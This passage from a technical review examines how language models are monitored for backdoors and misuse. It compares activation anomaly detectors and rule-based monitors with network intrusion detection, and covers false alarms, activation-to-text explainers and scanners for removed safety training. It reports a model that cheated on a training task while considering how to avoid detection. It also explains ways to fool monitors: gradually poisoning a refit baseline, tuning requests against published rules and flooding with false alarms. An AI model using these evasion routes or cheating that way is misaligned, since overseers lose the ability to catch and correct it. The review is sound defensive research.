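Min and colleagues left two cases out of their averages in which the trusted set wasn't clean. In both, about 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector. The models had learned the backdoor so broadly that they also showed the backdoor behaviour on prompts without the trigger, so the "normal" examples already contained it. With these cases included, the average share of triggered prompts that got through rises to 9.4% on Llama 3 and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers knew which models to exclude because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger wouldn't know this.

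## What an operator can do with an alert

When an anomaly detector catches a new backdoor, it shows only that some activity doesn't resemble its trusted set. Someone still has to work out what happened and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They thought much anomaly detection research stopped at separating unusual traffic from ordinary traffic, without turning the result into a report that a network operator could act on.

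Part of the gap comes from differences in local policy. File sharing may break the rules at a company but be acceptable at a university, and an operator can't tell which rules apply by measuring traffic.

### A named rule and a bare score

When the PHF rule fires, Snort displays "PHF probe!" and the address of the machine that received the request. The operator can check whether that machine has the flawed script. If it doesn't, the attack failed. If it does, the operator can remove the script and look for commands that the attacker ran.

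An anomaly detector watching the same machine might report that the machine's web traffic scored 7.3, above the threshold of 5. The operator would have to search the traffic for whatever raised the score, then decide whether it was an attack. The same contrast applies to alerts about a language model.

| Alert | What the operator learns | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Snort's PHF rule | Someone requested a flawed script from this machine | Check whether the machine has the script |
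| Network anomaly score | This machine's traffic is unusual | Find out what changed |
| GAVEL's phishing rule | The model created content and told someone to click, in these passages | Read the passages and judge whether they are a scam |
| Distance from trusted activations | The activations are unusual | Find out what is unusual about them |

Finding out what changed can take a lot of work even when the answer is trivial. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the short messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking team sat at the next desks and didn't know what it was. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts. A message from that person would have helped, but a better model of normal traffic would not have, because the traffic was abnormal.

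An alert can include the directions that contribute most to the distance, since the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of contributions from each direction. If the activation is nine standard deviations from average along direction 812, for example, that direction adds 81 to the total. But direction 812 has no label for what it represents, and if a new topic shifted hundreds of directions slightly, no short list of directions would account for the distance.

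A detector that scores every token could also highlight the highest-scoring passage, so the operator would at least know where to read. Min and colleagues' LCF can't do this because it scores only the last token of the prompt.

### How many false alarms people tolerate

Axelsson wanted at least half of all alerts to be real, but he found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He instead used evidence from people who supervise power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. It suggested that his target was too lenient, because most operators treat every alarm with extreme scepticism by the time half of the alarms are false. He thought this could happen even if operators had time to investigate every alarm.

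An intruder can take advantage of frequent false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to attack a building protected by an electronic alarm is during normal operation, because the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could try something similar on a language model by first sending many harmless prompts that set off the monitor.

Alahmadi and colleagues' study provides the direct evidence from security staff that Axelsson lacked, though it is not an experiment. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. However, only six agreed that intrusion detection systems were inadequate, while seven disagreed and seven were neutral.

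Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres for about an hour each, partly to explain this pattern and partly to learn why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a significant problem. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers (correct alerts with a legitimate explanation) probably explains much of that finding. An analyst can be tired of alerts about outdated software and still think the tool works as it should.

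The interviews don't support a fixed limit on the false alarms people will tolerate. The analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives added, "but we still have to look at them". Staff who work under contracts and procedures can't switch off an alarm just because it annoys them. But they can look at an alert without taking it seriously, and interviews are a poor way to measure whether they do.

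An operator can fail to act on a correct alert, as the US retailer Target did in 2013 when thieves stole its customers' card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool months earlier. The tool detected the malware, and the security team in Bangalore alerted the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. The researchers suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but one case can't establish that earlier false alarms were the cause.

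False alarms can also have the opposite effect. Some interviewees worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks. They reported pressure to pass on anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. The customer then has to sort the alerts.

The researchers recruited a small number of participants through existing contacts, mostly in Britain and in the security industry. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of problems analysts have than of how common those problems are.

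### Explanations and local knowledge

The analysts disliked alerts that came without an explanation, including alerts from signatures. Commercial vendors often keep their detection logic secret and supply only a one-sentence description. One incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that he couldn't have much respect for a tool "if you don't tell me the reason you fire", and he considered a secret signature with a vague name only a little better than a bare score.

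An open rule is easier to judge, even when it is bad. One interviewee described a signature for SQL injection that looks for the words "drop table", a command that deletes a database table. One of the company's customers sells a product with those words in its name, apparently a fold-down side table, and every sale triggers an alert. Nobody can safely turn the rule off, but anyone who sees the matched words can close the alert in seconds. Another analyst wanted alerts to include the matched content and a few bytes after it, because it was impossible to confirm that anything bad had happened without them.

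The interviewees had more respect for correlation rules, which combine evidence from several sources before raising an alarm. Their teams often wrote these rules for a particular network, so they already knew why a rule would fire. An operator who writes a GAVEL rule for one product would also know why it fires.

Analysts also relied on facts that don't appear in any alert. One team investigated a large volume of traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. Another analyst learned to check a customer's working week after a Friday without traffic turned out to be harmless. A language model provider has similar knowledge of its customers. A conversation full of threats means something different in an application for crime writers, so the operator needs to see which application it came from.

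Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each alarm indicated a true security problem, and why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

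The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alarms were false, since someone who dismissed every alarm would also score 83% if 83% of them were false. The lack of correct justifications matters more for activation monitors than for network monitors, because security analysts can often rely on years of experience with a network, while hardly anyone has comparable experience with a language model's activations. A provider that wants consistent decisions would have to record and check both the verdicts and the reasons for them.

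### When the label is wrong

Rozenfeld and colleagues complain that existing activation monitors may flag a conversation as hate speech without showing which part is responsible. GAVEL's classifier detects elements token by token, so an alert can point to the passage where each one appeared. The operator can also read the rule, which names each element and states the action to take.

An ordinary probe also scores each token, so it can highlight tokens too. GAVEL's advantage is that it divides "phishing" into parts that a reviewer can check separately. If the highlighted instruction to click leads to a charity's sign-up page, the reviewer can see that the elements are correct but the rule is too broad.

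A readable label can also lead an operator to trust a detector more than they should. When GAVEL reports a threat, its classifier may have responded to an angry tone instead. The operator can verify a match to the PHF rule by finding the string in the packet, but has to read the passage GAVEL flagged and judge whether it contains a threat.

Checking an alert by reading the text works well for threats, which are usually visible there. It works less well for the problems that make activation monitoring most attractive, where the text looks harmless but the processing behind it isn't. Suppose an element for deception fires on a polite and apparently accurate answer. The operator can't tell from the text or the label "deception" whether the model is deceiving the user or the classifier has made a mistake.

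A wrong explanation can be convincing. The guard model that Sadhu and colleagues tested usually cited the right clause but made little use of it in reaching its verdict. A reviewer who checked the citation would find it correct and could reasonably conclude that the verdict was based on that clause.

Alahmadi and colleagues recommend explanations that help an analyst judge when to trust the system. An activation monitor could do this by showing next to each label how many of its recent alerts were real. "Deception: 4 of the last 50 reviewed alerts were real" gives a reviewer more reason for caution than a probability of 0.97 from the classifier. To compile this record, reviewers need an independent way to check whether an alert was real, which is easiest for harms that are visible in the text.

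### Translating activations into text

An anomaly score comes with no label for an operator to check. A newer group of tools might provide one by translating activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, made from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

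Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and guessing the average activation every time gives 0. The tools in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

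This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Anthropic's team first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during the main training.

The descriptions have helped to explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses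 in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also describes a more worrying case. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

Descriptions of a model's unspoken thoughts are difficult to verify because nobody can directly observe, for example, whether the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions changed as one would expect. Testing came up more often in descriptions from real tests than in those from ordinary traffic, and less often after the researchers made a test more realistic.

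In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in activations, and applied the change to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output, though not reliably.

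Other tools give less detail but are simpler or offer more control. The Jacobian lens uses a single matrix at each layer to turn an activation into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out noisy groups of activations and filters out spurious words, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. A list such as "log, delete, hide" might help a reviewer, but it doesn't show who is hiding what.

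A reviewer can ask an activation oracle a question about an activation, such as what the user wants. Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, so an oracle may be unreliable on behaviour unlike its training examples, much as a probe is.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey considers this kind of monitoring increasingly urgent because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

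### From an anomaly score to a description

A provider could combine an anomaly detector with a verbaliser, which translates activations into words. The detector flags a conversation and identifies the tokens with the highest anomaly scores. The verbaliser then describes the activations at those tokens and their neighbours. A reviewer, or a second language model, looks for recurring claims in the descriptions and compares them with the conversation. If the descriptions repeatedly mention a hidden instruction, the reviewer can remove the suspected trigger, rerun the conversation and see whether the behaviour stops.

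Using the translator only on flagged tokens keeps its output short enough for an operator to read. If each description is 150 tokens long, translating ten flagged tokens would produce 1,500 tokens of text, while translating every token of a 1,000-token conversation would produce 150,000.

The most obvious risk is invented detail. For example, given a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. A claim counted as plausible if it fit the text, so the figures don't measure whether the tool is right about thoughts the text doesn't reveal.

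Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims appearing at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and they read descriptions mainly for themes and repetition. An operator could do the same. But the same verbaliser produces every description, and neighbouring activations have much in common, so five matching descriptions are much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

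*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether accurate reconstruction guarantees truthful descriptions, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. One translator was prepared normally, and another started from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After the main training, both translators rebuilt activations almost equally well.

| | Normal start | False start |
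|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second translator scored nearly as well as the first on FVE, the measure used in training, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. The main training also made the normal translator's claims less plausible. The test used one small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used, and even the normal translator was far less truthful than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. But the Claude translator had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a high FVE isn't evidence that a description is true.

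Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another test, the researchers ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. The demand disappeared from the translator's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn to use it as a code.

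The reviewer may also already have most of the useful information in a description. The descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token. Removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. A translator that wrote only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. So a translator can score well by describing the last token, while giving little accurate information about why the model's processing was unusual.

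Anomaly alerts have a further problem, because FVE and the Mahalanobis distance give weight to different directions. In the earlier example, activations had two numbers, both averaging zero, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A translator that conveys the first number perfectly and ignores the second has an FVE of 4/4.25, or 94%. The point (0, 2) is very unusual, with a Mahalanobis distance of 4, but only because of its second number. The translator would rebuild it as (0, 0), the exact average, and its description would make the case sound normal, so a reviewer might close a correct alert.

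The provider could check for this by running the anomaly detector on the rebuilt activation. If the original scores far above the threshold and the rebuilt version scores as normal, the description has left out whatever caused the alert, and the reviewer shouldn't use it to dismiss the case. If both score high in the same directions, the description probably contains some trace of the anomaly. Its claims could still be false, because the Qwen translator could rebuild activations from false statements. The reviewer would therefore still need to test the explanation by changing the prompt.

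## Keeping rules and baselines up to date

A false alarm often points to a problem the operator should fix, such as a rule that covers too much or a baseline (the monitor's record of normal activity) that no longer matches how people use the system. There is good evidence on how security teams maintain rules, but much less on how to maintain a baseline for a language model.

### How security teams maintain rules

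Security teams share rules in several formats. Snort and Suricata rules describe network packets. A YARA rule describes a file by listing strings or byte patterns and a condition that combines them. A Sigma rule describes an event in a computer's logs, such as a program starting with a certain command, and has a field for known harmless causes. Teams can translate Sigma rules into the search languages of different log systems. For *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) collected 3,635 valid rules from one public Sigma repository.

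*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks. The company used three commercial rule sets and one of its own. Together, the four sets contained about 130,000 rules between 2008 and 2021.

The company's developers write a rule when they learn of a new threat, for example by analysing malware. Many of these in-house rules then run in a test environment, and 26% of those never leave it. Commercial rules go straight into use because the company assumes the vendor has checked them.

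That assumption can fail. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage rules at nine organisations. Staff at one firm recalled a vendor's rule that flagged all use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol. SMB1 is a security risk, but many companies still used it legitimately, and the resulting flood of alerts "broke everything".

Tests on live traffic mainly measure false alarms, since the attack may never occur during the test. One analyst's team sends new rules to several of its biggest customers and treats a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written. But a rule that can never match because of a mistake would also pass.

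False alarms also lead to much of the later tuning. In *Ruling the Rules*, in-house rules that had caused at least one false-positive investigation received 1.74 updates on average, compared with 0.88 for rules that had led only to real incidents. In a sample of 50 updates to in-house rules, 36% made the rule more specific and 10% made it more general. All 17 people interviewed later cared about the number of alerts, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Teams rarely notice missed attacks, so little prompts them to broaden a rule again.

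The company rarely deletes a rule, because an attacker might return to an old tool. About 85% of the rules never raised an alert, while 672 rules produced 80% of the 62 million alerts. The 85% figure is uncertain because the alert logs end in 2018, so rules written after that could not appear in them. Vermeer and colleagues also lacked records of commercial rules that vendors had deleted before 2018, which could make the true share higher.

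A network team can keep thousands of unused rules with few false alarms, because an exact string seldom matches by accident. The learned elements in rules over activations sometimes fire by mistake, so unused rules add false alarms. For example, 100 unused rules, each with an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, would together flag about 9.5% of harmless conversations. An operator of GAVEL therefore has more reason than a network team to retire old rules.

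### Rules drafted by language models

Writing good rules takes skill that is hard to pass on. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) noted in *Ruling the Unruly* that nobody had produced a practical guideline for it. Several groups have instead tried having language models write the rules.

*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns malicious software packages into YARA rules and Semgrep rules, which match patterns in source code. A language model drafts rules from pieces of the package and merges the redundant ones. If a rule doesn't compile, the model uses the error message to try to repair it.

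The resulting 763 rules detected 91.8% of malicious packages with a precision of 85.2%. The collection contained 1,633 malicious packages and 500 legitimate ones. If both percentages cover the whole collection, the rules also flagged about 260 legitimate packages, roughly half of the legitimate total.

A rule can compile and still describe the wrong thing. Davaslioglu and Kompella tested for this by having several models write 188 Sigma rules. They scored each rule's structure automatically and used another language model to compare its content with a human-written rule. The scores below are out of 10, and "selectivity" means how well the rule avoids matching unrelated activity.

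| Model | Valid structure | Detection logic | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.64 | 3.83 | 4.69 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 6.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.45 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Sigma rules | 9.29 | 8.04 | 7.95 |

In one case, the human-written rule was meant to detect the download program curl opening a local file, and it required both the program's name and the text "file:///" in the command. The rule from gpt-oss-20b required only the text, so it would also match unrelated programs. The gpt-oss-20b rule scored 10 for structure and 4 for selectivity.

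The comparison has weaknesses. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models being tested. Davaslioglu and Kompella didn't run the rules on real logs, and their prompts included hints from the human-written rule, such as field names and sample values. Writing a rule from a threat report alone would be harder.

*GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) reports larger gains with a collection of 200,000 existing rules. The system raised detection of unseen attacks from 45% to 87.4% and cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 2.3%, which is still 23,000 false alarms per million harmless cases.

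GAVEL's rule-writing tool could also produce valid rules that describe the wrong thing. A second language model checks its drafts, but the tool generates test conversations from the same description it uses to write the rules. If the description omits a harmless use, such as a charity newsletter, the rule and its test may both leave it out. An operator should test drafted rules on real conversations.

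### How a baseline absorbs bad activity

Baselines go out of date even if no attacker is involved. When a company installs new software or a chatbot's users start asking about a new event, harmless activity can begin to score as abnormal. Refitting the baseline on recent activity can correct this, but it could also let an attacker gradually train the detector to accept his behavior, as Axelsson warned in 2000.

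Suppose a monitor tracks how many megabytes an account sends each day. The average is 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the monitor raises an alert at three standard deviations above average. Each night it updates the average:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's value

Each day, an intruder sends 25 megabytes more than the current average, which stays below the threshold. The average rises by 2.5 megabytes a day, so after 30 days it is 175 megabytes and the intruder can send 200. That is ten standard deviations above average under the original baseline, but only 2.5 under the updated one.

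A language model provider could face the same problem, and how serious it is depends on the anomaly score. Suppose an attack moves activations by ten standard deviations in one direction. If 2% of the conversations in the new baseline contain the attack, the standard deviation in that direction rises from 1 to about 1.7 and the attack's score falls from 10 to 5.7. If only 20 conversations in a million contain it, the score barely changes.

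Other scores are more easily distorted by attacks in the trusted set. A few dozen near-identical attacks could give the next one close neighbours, and so a low local outlier factor, however large the rest of the set is. If the score counts autoencoder features that are absent from the trusted set, a single bad conversation in the set stops all of its features from being counted in later conversations.

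If the provider refits the baseline only on conversations that raised no alert, attacks that the monitor missed will enter the baseline, and harmless new topics that it flagged will stay out and keep causing false alarms. Someone has to review at least some of the flagged conversations and add the harmless ones. Keeping the old baseline also helps, because the provider can then investigate conversations that score high on it but normal on the new one.

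A language model's weights stay fixed between releases, so a provider can replay a few hundred reference conversations each week and check whether their activations have changed. If they haven't but scores on live traffic are rising, the change must come from what users are sending. Network operators have no such test, because the network itself keeps changing.

Each replay has to contain the model's full input, including the system prompt. If the operator rewrites the system prompt, the activations of all later tokens can change even though the weights are the same.

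### What survives a model update

A new release or a fine-tune changes the model's weights, so the same reference conversations produce different activations. The next table shows what happens to GAVEL and a Mahalanobis baseline during such an update.

| | GAVEL | Mahalanobis baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can stay the same | Element texts and rules | Trusted texts, if the new model handles them normally |
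| Needs new activations | 300 texts for each of 23 elements | The whole trusted set |
| Needs refitting | The classifier | The average and covariance matrix |
| Needs new thresholds | One for each element | One for the distance |
| Needs checking | Whether each element still means what its name suggests | Whether the new model can be trusted on the trusted texts |

For GAVEL, most of this is computing work. The operator runs 6,900 short texts through the new model and trains a small classifier. To set the thresholds, the operator can also reuse the held-out misuse conversations and the 20 checked dialogues per element. If the new model has a different number of layers, the operator has to search again for the layers that work best.

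Rozenfeld and colleagues' tests on four models are good evidence that the written parts carry over. The tests don't show how quickly an old classifier fails if an operator forgets to retrain it after a small model update.

The baseline is quicker to refit because it needs no labels, but refitting undermines the reason for trusting it. The operator chose the trusted texts as ones on which the old model behaved normally. If the new model picked up a backdoor or a habit of deceiving users during training, and some of those texts trigger it, the new baseline will record that behaviour as normal. The backdoors that Min and colleagues' detector mostly missed had entered its trusted set in a similar way. A GAVEL classifier could also learn from a compromised model, but its rules would still define what counts as a violation.

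### A scanner for altered safety training

Operators can partly check a new or downloaded model by comparing its activations with those of a version they already trust. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner from Google that does this in 10 to 40 seconds. The scanner examines the model before use and doesn't monitor conversations.

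The scanner runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction, and the scanner measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

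A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training. If the operator has a stored baseline, the scanner also checks that each direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its baseline (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) and that the separation has changed by less than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models, some of which other people had altered to remove their refusals. The table gives results for harmful content.

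| Change | Separation | Similarity to the original | Fails separation check | Fails baseline comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data without refusals (Dolphin 2.9) | 1.3 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.3, down from 5.7 | 0.55 | Yes, with a warning | Yes |
| Refusal direction rotated (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.5, down from 4.7 | 0.83 | No | Disputable |
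| Fine-tuned to comply (DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5, down from 5.7 | Largely unchanged | No | No |

Messenger counts the altered Gemma model as detected because the similarity fell to 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer with the best separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation changed by about 15%, both within the scanner's stated limits. An operator would have to compare several layers to detect the alteration.

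DarkIdol is a clearer failure. It complied with nearly all of the 20 harmful prompts in a separate test, yet no layer in the range Messenger examined revealed the change. This may be less worrying for someone running a probe on the model, because DarkIdol's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe might therefore continue to recognise harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

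The altered Llama model has the opposite problem. The similarity is 0.55, so a probe that used the original direction would pick up only 55% of the remaining gap between the two groups' averages, and the probe's old threshold would probably be wrong.

The separation check is also imprecise. Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models, classified the fourteenth, and repeated this for each model. The check agreed with the models' labels in 10 of 14 cases. One disagreement was over a Mistral model labeled as instruction-tuned that complied with 95% of harmful prompts, so the scanner was arguably right. But with only 16 pairs per concept, the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the passing threshold.

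Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at lower precision, which is usually harmless, changed the separation by at most 4.4%. An ordinary update could change it much more. A failed comparison therefore shows only that the model has changed, so the operator still has to test its behaviour to find out whether the change matters.

### Sharing rules or keeping them secret

The four rule sets in *Ruling the Rules* barely overlapped, even though market leaders wrote three of them. A team that pools rules from several sources therefore covers more threats than it could alone. Published rules also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the mismatched element in GAVEL's phishing rule.

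Attackers can read published rules too. Someone with GAVEL's texts and rules could train a classifier on an open model and rewrite a request until no rule fires. The rewritten request would then have a good chance of getting past the monitor of a provider that runs the same model. If the provider's model is private, the attacker has to rely on the two models being similar enough.

A baseline is easier to keep secret because it comes from the provider's own conversations and fits only one model. For the same reasons, other operators can't use it and outsiders can't check it. *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the monitoring method is public and the provider keeps only a key secret.

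The company that Vermeer and colleagues studied bought shared rules for common threats and wrote private ones for advanced attacks on its clients. The private rules made up about 3% of the total but appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts judged real. A language model provider could similarly share its rules for common scams but not those aimed at its most capable attackers.

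## Using rules and anomaly scores together

An operator who maintains both rules and a baseline must decide what to do when only one raises an alert. Researchers have wanted to combine the two almost from the start. Axelsson credits Halme and Kahn, and also Teresa Lunt, with proposing this in 1988 so that one system could detect a wide range of attacks.

### What the early combined systems showed

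Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) combined anomaly detection with rules in IDES, a system built at the research institute SRI International. IDES learned how each user normally behaved and flagged departures from that behavior. It also had an expert system, which applied hand-written rules for known weaknesses and intrusion scenarios.

*Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) describes SRI's next version. Its statistical part and its rules examined the same audit records in parallel and passed their results to a third component, the resolver, which determined what the security officer would see. One unusual action by a user could generate hundreds of audit records and therefore hundreds of alarms, so the resolver removed the redundant ones. The officer could also silence alerts about a user who was about to do something unusual,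 but NIDES still logged them.

In a related project, SRI tested whether the statistical part could recognise a program running under another program's name. The statistical part detected 101 of 130 cases (78%), with a false positive rate of 1.3%. The test didn't include the rules, so it doesn't show how much better the combination works than either part alone.

In *Experience with EMERALD to DATE*, a paper on SRI's next system, Neumann and Porras (1999) report that profiling what programs do worked better than profiling individual users. It required far fewer profiles, the profiles were more stable, and false alarms and misses both fell considerably. A language model provider might also do better with one baseline per application than one per customer.

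They also argued against making the statistical part raise fewer false alarms, because that requires knowing what the threats look like, and anomaly detection is supposed to work without that knowledge. They preferred to let the resolver discard harmless anomalies and to write a new rule whenever an anomaly turned out to be a new attack.

Most of this comes from the people who built the systems. Miller (2000), who had helped evaluate IDES and NIDES for the US Navy, gave an outside opinion in *More on EMERALD*, a mailing list message. He remembered a sound product with great potential that was "sorely lacking in the human factors end of things".

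### Alerting on either detector or only on both

The simplest ways to combine two detectors are to raise an alert if either one fires, or only if both do. Suppose each has a false positive rate of 1%, and one catches 90% of attacks and the other 80%. If their errors are independent, both fire on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attacks and on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless conversations. At least one fires on 98% of attacks and 1.99% of harmless conversations.

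The false positive rates are very different if the detectors share half of their false alarms:

| Alert when | Attacks caught, independent misses | False positive rate, independent | False positive rate, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector fires | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Either fires | 98% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Both fire | 72% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption because it requires the second detector to flag only 1% of the harmless conversations that the first one flags, the same rate as for the rest. A conversation on an unfamiliar topic could easily set off both. If 20 conversations in a million are bad and both detectors must fire to raise an alert, about one alert in eight is real when their errors are independent, and about one in 350 when they share half of their false alarms.

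The two detectors can also miss the same attacks. If the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 80%, all of which the first also catches, alerting when either fires catches 90%, so the second detector adds only false alarms. Alerting only when both fire catches 80%, instead of the 72% expected if their misses were independent.

The 98% also overstates the benefit of the "either" arrangement, because its false positive rate is nearly twice that of one detector. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator would have to raise both thresholds until each detector had a false positive rate of about 0.5%, and each would then miss more attacks. The fair comparison is between the combination at those thresholds and the better detector alone at a 1% false positive rate.

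If an alert requires both a rule match and a high anomaly score, an attack that no rule describes can never raise one, however abnormal its activations are. The operator then loses the main reason for having an anomaly detector. The score can still help filter out false alarms from an overly broad rule, but only if the harmless matches look normal. A charity newsletter would probably look normal if the trusted set contains newsletters.

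A monitor that alerts when either a rule fires or the anomaly score is high can still catch new attacks, but the detector with the higher false positive rate largely determines the number of false alarms. For example, a set of rules with a false positive rate of 0.01% and an anomaly score with a rate of 1% together flag about 1% of harmless conversations. The operator can make these false alarms less disruptive by responding differently to each detector, for instance by blocking a conversation when a rule fires but running a second check when only the anomaly score is high.

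### Do different detectors make different mistakes?

Johnston and colleagues compared several anomaly detectors on their Alice and Bob models and found that those using activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance results correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from counting unseen autoencoder features. They correlated at only 0.60 with those from a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much parts of the model affect its answer.

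Each data point in these correlations is the performance of a pair of detectors on one task at one layer. The high correlations show that if the Mahalanobis distance fails on a whole task, adding another score based on activations is unlikely to help. They don't measure whether two detectors make mistakes on the same questions. Two detectors that both catch 80% of the Bob cases in a task might miss the same 20% or completely different ones.

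Attribution looked more promising as a partner. It was worse overall, but it did modestly better than chance in a number of cases where activations did no better than chance, and the reverse was much less common. Even so, simple combinations of the two brought no improvement. EleutherAI gives the average AUROCs from an earlier round of tests on Mistral, all using the Mahalanobis distance:

| What the detector used | Average AUROC |
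|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 |
| Attribution | 0.805 |
| Both, joined into one list before scoring | 0.850 |
| Both, scored separately and then averaged | 0.843 |

A poor result from equal weighting is limited evidence against combining two scores, because giving a weaker score as much weight as a stronger one can easily make the result worse. On questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers, combining attribution with activations did slightly better than activations alone, at 0.869 against 0.856. The operator would still need to know when to rely on attribution, and learning that usually takes labelled bad cases.

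There seems to be no published measurement of how often a GAVEL-style rule and an anomaly score raise false alarms on the same conversations. An operator could measure this without examples of attacks by counting how many harmless conversations in ordinary traffic set off each detector and how many set off both.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Another option is to run a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on what the first detector flags. The average cost per conversation is

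cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check

Raising an alert only when the second check agrees with the first is a version of requiring both. The difference is that the operator can set the first check's threshold low and accept many more false alarms from it, because each one uses only some computing time.

Functional attribution checks whether trusted examples explain an output. Because it is slow, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* suggests using it only to confirm cases flagged by a faster activation-based monitor with a low threshold. At 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, checking a million conversations a day would require about 139 H100 chips running around the clock. Checking 5% of them would require about seven.

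The drawback of this saving is that the second check cannot catch an attack that the first one misses. On the contextual backdoor, the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.761. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for normal and backdoored cases, a threshold that flags 5% of normal cases would catch only about 26% of backdoored ones, and the whole system could catch no more than that even with a perfect second check. The arrangement therefore works worst on attacks that the first check detects poorly, which are the ones that most need the second check.

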